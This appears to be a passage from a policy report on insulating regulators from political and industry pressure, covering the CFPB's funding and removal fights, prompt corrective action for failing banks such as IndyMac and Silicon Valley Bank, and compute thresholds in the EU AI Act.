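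The Bureau also influenced banks without issuing formal orders. By its own count, banks' income from overdraft and bounced-payment fees fell from about $12 billion in 2019 to under $6 billion in 2023. The Bureau was criticising these fees in public but had not yet limited them. Competition from online banks that charged no such fees explains part of the fall.

The Bureau also wrote rules, including one in force since 2014 that requires mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay. Several others did not last. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a recent rule by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees. The agency then may not issue a similar rule unless a new law authorizes it.

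| Rule | Main effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration, 2017 | Stopped companies from using contracts to block class actions | Congress, 2017 |
| Payday loans, 2017 | Made lenders check that borrowers could repay | The Bureau repealed this part, 2020 |
| Credit card late fees, 2024 | Cut most late fees at large issuers to $8 | A court, 2025, at the joint request of the Bureau and industry groups |
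| Overdrafts, 2024 | Limited most fees at large banks to $5 or the bank's costs | Congress, 2025 |
| Medical debt, 2025 | Removed medical bills from credit reports | A court, 2025, at the joint request of the Bureau and industry groups |

The Bureau's own leaders ended the payday rule and helped end the rules on late fees and medical debt. They could do so because a new president had appointed them, and secure funding does not stop a president from replacing the Bureau's leaders.

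### Two Supreme Court rulings

The Bureau's first big defeat in the Supreme Court concerned its director. The Bureau had demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that offered help with debts, and the firm refused, arguing that the Bureau's structure was unconstitutional. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held by five votes to four that Congress could not protect a single director with so much power from dismissal. The Bureau, then led by President Trump's appointee Kathleen Kraninger, agreed with the firm on this question, so the Court had to invite an outside lawyer to argue the other side.

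Trump had not fired the director in the case, although Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes it that way. Joe Biden was the first president to benefit from the ruling. He asked for Kraninger's resignation in January 2021 and got it, almost three years before her term ended. Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025. The Court had applied the same reasoning to the head of the federal housing finance agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), as Ballotpedia notes.

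A trade group for payday lenders challenged the Bureau's funding in court, arguing that the Constitution forbids spending public money without an appropriation and that a permanent claim on the Fed's money is not an appropriation. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a stated source for stated purposes, a definition that doesn't require the law to expire after a year.

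The 2024 ruling still stands, and it applies well beyond consumer finance. The Constitution would allow Congress to fund an AI regulator permanently from a source outside the annual budget.

### The cut to the maximum

After the ruling, opponents of the Bureau's funding had only one clear way to change it, which was to pass a new law. In 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses, the House had passed a bill to make the Bureau depend on appropriations. The bill failed in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

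In July 2025 Republicans avoided that obstacle by using budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that requires only a simple majority. They lowered the formula's rate from 12% to 6.5%, which would have reduced the fiscal 2025 maximum from $823 million to about $446 million. Senate Republicans had first proposed a rate of zero, but the official who advises the Senate on its procedures found that this broke the rules of reconciliation.

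The formula therefore protected the Bureau's budget for 15 years, but it now helps the Bureau's opponents, because the lower rate stays in force until both houses and the president agree to raise it. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the funding and lock it in, according to *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026). *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package* (Heltman, 2026) describes a House Republican proposal to bring the Bureau under annual appropriations and curb several of its powers.

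### An acting director who wanted to close it

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also became the Bureau's acting director in February 2025. He ordered the staff to stop work and told the Fed that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Mick Mulvaney, who held both jobs during Trump's first administration, had also requested nothing in January 2018 and run the Bureau on its reserves. Both directors could refuse the money because the funding formula had always set a maximum but no minimum.

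In an opinion of 7 November 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, gave the administration a legal argument for refusing to fund the Bureau. Dodd-Frank says the Bureau's money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings". The office concluded that the Fed had no such earnings, so the Bureau could receive nothing, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach to head CFPB* (2025) reports.

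The dispute is over whether "earnings" means income or profit. Suppose the Fed receives $160 billion in interest in a year and pays banks $230 billion in interest on their deposits. Its earnings are $160 billion if the word means income and zero if it means profit. The Fed had made losses like this since 2022, after interest rates rose sharply. If the administration were right that "earnings" means profit, a law meant to give the Bureau stable funding would cut off that funding whenever the Fed lost money for a few years, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

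A federal judge ruled in September 2026 that Trump's attempt to halt the CFPB's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other federal judges had already reached similar conclusions, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026).

Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked mass layoffs of the Bureau's staff in March 2025, after the employees' union sued, because the administration seemed likely to destroy the Bureau before the court could decide the case. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold* reports that a three-judge appeals panel later ruled for the administration. The full appeals court then threw out that decision and took up the case itself, according to Law & Crime.

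On 31 March 2026 the Bureau adopted a new plan to cut its staff from 1,174 to 556 and asked the court to let it start at once. The full court refused on 19 June and sent the plan back to Judge Jackson, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) calls the plan a cut of about two-thirds, but that is correct only relative to the roughly 1,700 people who worked there in early 2025, more than 500 of whom had already left.

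The dispute is on hold. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026) reports that the Bureau and the union agreed in July to wait for the Senate to vote on a permanent director. Judge Jackson's order against mass layoffs stays in force in the meantime, and the two sides must report to the court on 4 January 2027 if there is still no director. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026) notes that no court has finally decided how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created.

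The Bureau's finances look better than its leaders had predicted. Vought had told the appeals court that the Bureau would run out of money by the last quarter of 2026 under the lower maximum. In July the Bureau's chief financial officer told Judge Jackson that it could keep its current staff indefinitely, as long as its costs rose no faster than pay in general. The 6.5% rate is therefore enough for a smaller Bureau, but could not fund the Bureau as it was in 2024.

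Vought left in August, and Mark Paoletta took over as acting director, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Paoletta becomes CFPB acting director* (2026). Trump's nominee for the permanent job, Brian Johnson, is an executive at the bank Capital One and was the Bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 in September, over Democrats' objections that he was too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had not voted by early December.

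Calling all this capture by banks would be too simple. Vought told Congress in July that the Bureau was "weaponized, out-of-control" and had gone far beyond its mandate, according to *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (2026). That objection is ideological and doesn't depend on lobbying. The main business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, takes a milder line. Its *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026) asks for predictable rules and cost-benefit analysis, and calls the Bureau's mission critical. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, policy on fees has moved a long way towards what lenders wanted, and lenders' trade groups sued to get it there. But nobody has shown that lenders caused the attempt to close the Bureau.

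### Whether Congress can still protect a regulator's heads

Congress protected the members of dozens of commissions from removal so that they could decide cases without fear of losing their jobs. Under this protection, the president can dismiss an official only for a reason listed in law, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved it in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. *Seila Law* left that precedent in place because the FTC has five members and the Bureau has only one director.

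In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The law did not allow dismissal for that reason, and Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who can't carry out every law without help. Officials who exercise that power must answer to the president, and the majority thought they would do so only if the president could dismiss them at will. The majority counted the FTC's powers to write binding rules, judge cases and take companies to court as executive.

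Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Fed should be an exception. The Court ruled the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, that Congress may protect the Fed's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition".

Congress therefore almost certainly can't create a powerful AI regulator whose heads the president cannot dismiss. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads the decision as covering any commission that carries out a law against private parties. A commission that licensed AI models or fined developers would clearly do that. Putting it inside the Federal Reserve System probably wouldn't help, because the Bureau's director lost protection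 from dismissal even though Dodd-Frank had placed the Bureau there.

Congress may still be able to protect the heads of a body that tests AI models and publishes the results but can't order a company to do anything. States have more freedom because the ruling concerns the powers of the president, not governors. California or New York could protect the head of a state AI regulator if the state's constitution allowed it.

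As substitutes, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members present for a decision. Congress could also require more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other side. A president who can dismiss members can undermine both ideas by leaving too few for a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox.

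Much then depends on what happens when the commission can't act. Suppose a law creates a five-member AI commission that needs four votes for any decision, and the president dismisses two members. If developers need the commission's approval to release a model, they can't release any, and they will press the president to fill the seats. If developers may release models unless the commission votes to stop them, the dismissals remove the restraint.

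### Does insulation resist capture?

The case for insulating a regulator from politicians rests on three premises:

1. Industries often steer regulators by persuading politicians to threaten their budgets or their heads' jobs.
2. Permanent funding and protection from removal take these threats away.
3. A regulator that is free of the threats will serve the public better.

The history of Fannie Mae's regulator supports the claim about budget threats, and the CFTC's budget is consistent with it. But budgets are only one channel of influence, and insulating a regulator's budget does not address agenda-setting.

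Funding an agency outside the annual budget removes the yearly threat to its money, but legislators can still change the law that provides the funding. Changing it at the Bureau took opponents 15 years and required control of both houses and the presidency, along with a procedure that avoided the Senate's 60-vote rule. The Bureau's funding was therefore much better protected than the CFTC's. Federal regulators outside the Fed have, however, largely lost their protection from removal.

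The claim that a regulator free of threats will serve the public better is the weakest of the three, because it depends on who runs the agency. A president friendly to industry can appoint a lenient director, and protection from removal would then keep that director in office under the next president. If *Seila Law* had gone the other way, Biden would have had to keep Kraninger, who had repealed the main part of the payday rule, until December 2023. Removal protection delays change in both directions, so it helps a restraint only if the people in office when the protection takes effect want to enforce that restraint.

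Critics also object to insulation on democratic grounds. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people, so an official the president can't dismiss answers to nobody the voters chose. Suppose voters elect a president who promised to speed up AI development. If an insulated agency could keep blocking new models for five years, the election would have changed very little. The Court added that agencies free of the president's control often become more subservient to Congress, which industries also lobby.

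This objection has force, but it exaggerates the Bureau's independence. Congress wrote the Bureau's funding formula and later cut it, overturned two of the rules in the table, and required the director to report to it twice a year. Courts could strike down the Bureau's decisions. Presidential control is a rough substitute for control by voters, because Stigler's point that a single rule hardly ever decides an election applies to presidential as well as legislative elections.

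The strength of the objection depends on what an agency does. It is hard to justify letting officials whom nobody can remove decide how much AI risk a country should accept, because that is a political question. But voters lose little if such officials check whether a developer ran the tests that a statute requires, which is mostly a question of fact.

Events since 2025 raise a more practical problem. The designers of the funding formula expected threats from outside the Bureau, so they made its money independent of Congress but still left it to the director to request. American Banker's *With CFPB nominee lapse, Vought continues as acting director* notes that Vought openly intended to shut the Bureau down. In July 2026 he urged a House panel to further restrict the agency's funding and powers, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

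A different part of Dodd-Frank, the list of duties the Bureau must perform, slowed Vought down. Judge Jackson could order the Bureau to keep enough staff for those duties, and the employees' union had a reason to sue and the money to do so. A law for an AI regulator could go further by paying it a fixed sum automatically every quarter (the California privacy agency's guaranteed minimum comes close to this), setting dates for inspections and reports, and letting outside groups sue if the regulator misses those dates.

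None of this can make a reluctant regulator enforce the law vigorously. A court can keep 1,174 people on the payroll, but it can't easily order them to bring a case that their director doesn't want. In January 2025 the Bureau sued Capital One, Johnson's employer, accusing it of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. The Bureau dropped the case the next month, under Vought. No evidence connects Johnson with that decision, but at his confirmation hearing he took no issue with any of Vought's decisions (Roland, 2026, *US CFPB nominee Johnson says he doesn’t differ with any Vought decisions*).

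## Automatic intervention in failing US banks

In 1991, Congress wrote triggers for intervention in failing banks into law because it no longer trusted supervisors to act on their own. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors had left hundreds of insolvent lenders open, sometimes under pressure from politicians, and the delay made the eventual losses much larger.

### The savings and loan crisis

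Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages, mostly at fixed rates for up to 30 years. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. Valued at market prices, most of the industry was soon insolvent. Its supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, practised forbearance, meaning it chose not to act although it had grounds to. Between 1980 and 1982 it cut the minimum net worth it required of thrifts from 5% to 3%, and it allowed accounting methods that hid losses.

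The Board had some reason to wait. The insurance fund that repaid depositors couldn't afford to close every insolvent thrift, and a fall in interest rates would make some of them solvent again. But leaving an insolvent thrift open is dangerous, because its owners have nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes 10 more than it owns, and its managers can make a bet that gains or loses 20 with equal odds. If the bet succeeds, the owners have 10, and if it fails, the insurer's loss grows from 10 to 30. On average the bet gives the owners 5 and costs the insurer an extra 5. Insured depositors have no reason to take their money out, so only the supervisor can stop the bet.

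Thrifts also lobbied to keep the insurance fund small, which made closures harder. In 1987 the Reagan administration asked Congress for $15 billion to refill the fund. The main thrift trade group pressed for $5 billion, and Congress approved $10.8 billion. Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 thrifts failed. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, later estimated the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

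The most notorious case was Lincoln Savings, a California thrift that the property developer Charles Keating bought in 1984. Examiners from the Board's San Francisco office found that it had invested far more in risky ventures than the rules allowed. In April 1987 five US senators, Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle, met the examiners and asked why the inquiry was taking so long. Keating had raised about $1.3 million for their campaigns and causes, and when asked later whether the money had influenced politicians to take up his case, he said he certainly hoped so.

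The examiners recommended seizing Lincoln a month after the meeting. Instead, the Board's new chairman took the case away from San Francisco and had staff in Washington start another examination. Lincoln stayed open until April 1989, and its failure cost the government about $3 billion. The senators had no power to order the delay, and nobody can prove that their meeting caused it. But the law set no date by which the Board had to close a failing thrift, so Keating could always ask for more time.

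Supervisors of ordinary banks weren't much firmer. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reviewed 72 cases and concluded that supervisors should have used stronger measures in 37. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with banks, even some that knew about their problems but had not corrected them. When supervisors did take aggressive action, the bank's condition usually improved.

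### What the law requires

In December 1991 Congress ordered supervisors to take "prompt corrective action" whenever a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything at the values in its accounts and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before the deposit insurance fund has to.

The law sorts banks into five categories. BankersOnline reproduces the current ratios for the top category, and eCFR's *§ 324.10 Minimum capital requirements* gives the minimums a bank must meet to count as adequately capitalised.

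| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
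| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

Common equity is the shareholders' own money, tier 1 capital adds some kinds of preferred shares, and total capital adds weaker buffers against losses, such as loan-loss reserves. Each of the three is divided by risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond counts for little or nothing and a business loan counts in full. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all assets, however safe they are. The worst of a bank's four ratios decides its category.

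The statute (govinfo, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*) sets out the duties. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. A bank that becomes undercapitalised must generally submit a plan to restore its capital within 45 days, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to decide on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank can't grow and normally can't open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business.

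If a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, the supervisor must take at least one of several listed actions, such as making the bank sell shares, shrink, merge with another bank or dismiss its managers. Its senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without the supervisor's written approval.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the supervisor has 90 days to put it into receivership, in which the FDIC takes over and sells or winds up the bank. The supervisor can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees that it would work better, and it must document why. This exception lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the quarter that starts 270 days after it first became so, the supervisor must close it. The only exception is for a bank that meets four conditions, including a positive net worth,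 and that the heads of the supervisory agency and the FDIC both certify as viable. A supervisor determined to delay could therefore keep a bank open for only about a year.

These details make forbearance harder to grant quietly. The FDIC pays when a bank fails, so it has a strong reason to refuse a delay that only helps the owners. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must report on what the supervisor did, and any member of Congress can ask for the report.

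Congress gave supervisors much more freedom over the levels. They set nearly all of the ratios by regulation, and could lower them the same way. Congress fixed a floor only for the last category, where supervisors can't set the threshold below tangible equity of 2% of assets.

### A bank that loses money twice

A hypothetical bank has assets of 1,000 and equity of 40, so it owes depositors and other creditors 960. All its equity is tangible and counts as tier 1 capital, its risk-weighted ratios are no worse than its leverage ratio, and its assets change only through losses.

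| | Assets | Equity | Equity / assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | Adequately capitalised |
| After a loss of 12 | 988 | 28 | 2.8% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| After a further loss of 10 | 978 | 18 | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised |

At 4.0% the bank is exactly at the minimum, so it can't pay a dividend. The loss of 12 is only 1.2% of its assets, but it takes the bank past the undercapitalised category. The bank must now write a plan, and the supervisor must also act. To get back to 4%, the bank could raise 12 from investors or sell 288 of its assets and use the money to repay debts, since 28 is 4% of 700. Investors may well refuse, because their money would mostly protect the creditors.

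The further loss of 10 starts the 90-day period. On paper, the bank can still pay everyone, since it has assets of 978 and debts of 960. Congress set the threshold above zero so that regulators would step in while a bank could still pay its debts. If the FDIC closes the bank now and sells the assets for at least 960, the owners lose most of their money and the insurance fund loses nothing, leaving aside the FDIC's own expenses.

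### How the law performed in the 2008 crisis

For its first 15 years the law looked like a success. In 2007 GAO (the same auditor, renamed the Government Accountability Office) found that the number of undercapitalised banks and thrifts had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and that supervisors had generally applied the law as written. A strong economy explains part of the fall, but there is some evidence that the law helped too. In 2001 the economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks had responded to the law by raising their capital ratios, without taking on more credit risk to compensate.

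Researchers at the regulatory agencies had doubts about the capital triggers even in the 1990s. One study found that examiners usually knew about a bank's problems before its capital fell far enough to trigger intervention. Another applied the new capital categories to banks from 1984 to 1989 and found that most of those at serious risk of failure would not have counted as undercapitalised.

The 2008 crisis confirmed these doubts. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked banks from the start of 2006 to September 2010. In that time, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the law. Only 30 of the 569 were open and in reasonable health at the end. Most of the other survivors were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

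All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without triggering the law. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the law had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to negative $20.9 billion at the end of 2009.

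At the median rate, the bank in the example would have cost the fund about 270, although its accounts still showed equity of 18 when the deadline began to run. The assets of real failing banks were evidently worth far less than their accounts showed.

GAO's comparison is a weak test of the law as a whole because it covers only banks that failed, so it misses any bank that raised capital early to avoid the triggers. The comparison group was also small, with 25 banks that were generally larger. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, and that the 90-day deadline gives the FDIC time to find buyers, who then bid more for the failed bank. Federal regulators also valued the law because it helps state supervisors close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, which bears directly on capture. Still, the law was meant to protect the insurance fund, and it did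 not do so in the first crisis that tested it.

Supervisors did no better when using their own discretion. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failure, and the median bank had been on it for 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Supervisors could see trouble coming but often took no formal action, much as GAO had found in 1991.

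### Why capital falls late

A bank's accounts show a bad loan at close to its original value until the bank sets money aside for the loss. Managers decide when to do that, and they have strong reasons to hope for a recovery. IndyMac, a California thrift that failed in 2008, is an example. Its senior managers saw signs as early as 2004 that house prices might fall, but its loss reserves shrank as a share of its loans until 2007, according to the US Treasury inspector general's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009).

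Other indicators worsen sooner. GAO found that in early 2008, loans in serious arrears and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.3% at healthy ones, and the gap had been widening since 2006. A GAO model that combined several such indicators, using data from early 2008, estimated the average chance of failing within a year at 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the law and 3% for healthy banks.

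A 20% chance of failure is a good reason to inspect a bank but a poor reason to close it, since four out of five banks with that score should survive the year. An early trigger will always catch some companies that would have been fine, so it is easier to defend if it requires a mild response, such as an inspection or a halt to dividends, and leaves severe action to a later trigger. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted the law changed in some way. Bankers instead used the report to support their complaint that regulators were too fixated on capital, as American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* reported. Supervisors later raised the tier 1 ratios and added the one for common equity, but capital remains the only automatic trigger.

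Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 showed how badly book capital can mislead. The bank served technology start-ups, whose deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank value a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. At the end of 2022, the bank's parent company reported about $16 billion in equity. It also had about $15 billion in losses on bonds valued this way, which it disclosed in the notes to its accounts but did not deduct from its capital.

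The bank therefore counted as well capitalised, with a leverage ratio of about 8%. With these losses subtracted, and ignoring taxes, its equity would have been less than 1% of its assets, below the threshold for critically undercapitalised banks. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss. Most of its customers' deposits were above the insurance limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, before any stage of prompt corrective action had begun. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, but supervisors could decide what to do next about them.

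The obvious remedy is to measure capital at market prices, but a strict trigger based on those prices could have shut many banks that turned out to be sound. US banks together had about $620 billion in unrealised losses on bonds at the end of 2022, and nearly all of them survived. When interest rates rise, customers who leave their money in low-interest accounts become more valuable to a bank, and a measure that counts only the fall in bond prices leaves out this gain. A trigger based on uninsured deposits might have worked better in this case, though it would have missed many of the failures of 2008, which began with bad loans.

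### How IndyMac stayed above a threshold

IndyMac's supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had replaced the Bank Board in 1989. The thrift grew quickly by making mortgages and selling them to investors, and it often didn't check what borrowers earned. In late 2007 investors stopped buying, which left IndyMac with $10.7 billion in loans it couldn't sell. It relied more and more on brokered deposits, large sums that brokers place with banks offering high interest rates. Only a well-capitalised bank can take these freely, and an adequately capitalised one needs the FDIC's permission.

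In May 2008 IndyMac's auditor found that corrections to its 31 March accounts would push its total capital ratio below 10%, to 9.98% according to American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating*. On 9 May, in a call with the auditor, IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director whether money the parent company was paying in that day could count towards its March capital. The director agreed. Treasury OIG's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) reports that the parent paid in $50 million, and that IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, just enough to remain well capitalised. The auditor accepted this only because the OTS had approved it.

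The official was Darrel Dochow, who had led the Washington staff that took over supervision of Lincoln Savings from the San Francisco examiners. Phillips and Holzer call him a controversial figure in the supervisory lapses of the 1980s in *Regulator Let IndyMac Backdate Infusion*.

Treasury OIG found backdated capital at five thrifts besides IndyMac. At one, a more senior OTS official had told the regional office to have the capital backdated. At another, the OTS objected in advance but let the entry stand when the thrift went ahead anyway. The OTS discovered two more cases afterwards and let those entries stand too, one of them because the period for correcting the report had ended. It made only one thrift reverse the entry.

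IndyMac failed on 11 July 2008 after customers withdrew $1.55 billion in a run. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. The OTS's director, John Reich, argued that the $18 million was a small factor and that brokered deposits were already declining. He was right that bad loans caused the failure. ProPublica's *IndyMac exposes rift between regulators* puts the cost of the delay in the tens of millions of dollars, a tiny part of the total. But the backdating took a decision away from the FDIC, which had the most to lose, while it could still have limited IndyMac's borrowing.

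The OTS's ordinary supervision probably did more damage than the backdating. According to the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, the OTS sometimes had as many as 40 examiners working on IndyMac, and they identified many of the problems. Yet the OTS gave the thrift the second-best of five ratings until early 2008. It took no enforcement action until June, when IndyMac was still not on its list of problem thrifts.

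### A supervisor that lenders could leave

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) funded itself with compulsory fees from the thrifts it supervised. But US lenders can choose between several kinds of charter, and the charter determines the supervisor, so a thrift that disliked the OTS could become a bank and pay a different supervisor. The OTS could also attract new fee-paying lenders, such as Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, which moved to it in 2007.

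The lender Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's income, according to a Senate investigation published in 2011. Losing the bank would have forced the agency to cut staff. The agency repeatedly found poor lending at Washington Mutual but took little formal action before the bank collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history.

Fees gave the OTS a motive for leniency, but they may not be the main reason it was lenient. The agency's staff seem to have believed in the mortgage boom, and Treasury OIG found that they saw IndyMac's growth and profits as evidence of good management. Supervisors who didn't depend on thrifts for income also missed the crisis. Congress nevertheless abolished the OTS in 2010 and moved most of its work to the supervisor of national banks, which left lenders with one fewer federal regulator to choose from. A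 levy protects a regulator from a boycott only if companies can't switch to another one.

### Rules and discretion

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the general argument for binding officials. They imagined a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the government's best choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. It would do better under a rule it couldn't break.

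Bank supervision has the same structure. A supervisor wants banks to believe that it will close them if they lose their capital, because the threat makes them careful. But when a large bank gets into trouble, closing it destroys jobs and disrupts borrowers, and waiting might save it. Bankers who expect the supervisor to wait take more risk beforehand. This can happen even when everyone is honest and competent, so replacing the officials won't solve the problem. Lobbying makes it worse, because a banker only has to persuade an official to wait, which the official is already tempted to do.

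Discretion also makes supervision depend on who is in charge. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. They found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade the same bank.

The usual objection to rules is that nobody can foresee every case, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports it. Another is that banks will lobby over the measurement instead of the decision. If a supervisor must act when a capital ratio falls below 10%, a bank can try to change what counts as capital, when it counts, or who has to report it. IndyMac did this with one phone call. The industry as a whole does it more openly. In March 2009, members of Congress pressed the body that writes US accounting standards to relax its rules on valuing assets at market prices, as banks wanted. It did so three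 weeks later, and banks could then report more capital without raising any. Any law with a numerical trigger has this weakness, including AI laws that apply above a set amount of training compute.

The objection is true, but a rule can still be better than discretion. An official with discretion can wait without ever explaining why, while evading a trigger usually requires someone to change a public standard or falsify a record. IndyMac's auditor kept a note of the call. The note reached the inspector general through the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FDIC, and both OTS officials who had approved backdating were put on leave. However, they were caught only after IndyMac had failed, and a supervisor less willing to cooperate would have been more useful than the note. A trigger is safest when the body that takes the measurement has something to lose if the measurement is wrong,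 as the FDIC does and the OTS did not.

Prompt corrective action has been law for 35 years, and supervisors still use it. In July, the Fed issued an order against Small Business Bank, which had already received two other enforcement actions since 2023 (Campbell 2026, *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'*). Most of the recent changes affect the discretionary supervision meant to catch problems earlier. In an August 2026 rule, the FDIC and the OCC, which supervises national banks, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule also sets a higher threshold for formally criticizing a bank (Sanneh 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). Banks want regulators to go further by tightening limits on downgrades and perhaps eliminating the separate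 rating for management (Law360, *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*).

There is a reasonable case for this, since examiners who spend their time on paperwork may miss real dangers, as they did at some banks before 2008. But if examiners step in less often, more depends on the automatic trigger, which reacts late. Regulators have also proposed letting banks hold less capital. In *New capital proposals set the banking industry on a dangerous course*, Mendez (2026) compares this with the run-up to earlier crises. Regulators can lower most capital requirements on their own authority, but reducing the 2% floor would take an act of Congress.

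## Compute thresholds and fixed dates in AI law

AI laws have numerical triggers too, usually based on a model's training compute. A developer that passes a compute threshold must test its model, publish documents about it and report accidents. These consequences are milder than those for a bank that falls below its capital thresholds, which must stop growing and may have to close. Some AI laws also set fixed dates when duties take effect without any further decision by an official. Since 2025 the EU and Colorado have postponed such dates while companies lobbied for delay, though the EU also had a good reason to do so.

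### What happens above the threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could harm health, safety or basic rights on a large scale. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the act uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

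Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers can know early that they will pass it because they reserve computing power before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. That model's developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

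The default favours supervision. A model above the compute threshold is in the class unless the company persuades the Commission to remove it, so on the act's wording the duties still apply if the Commission never replies.

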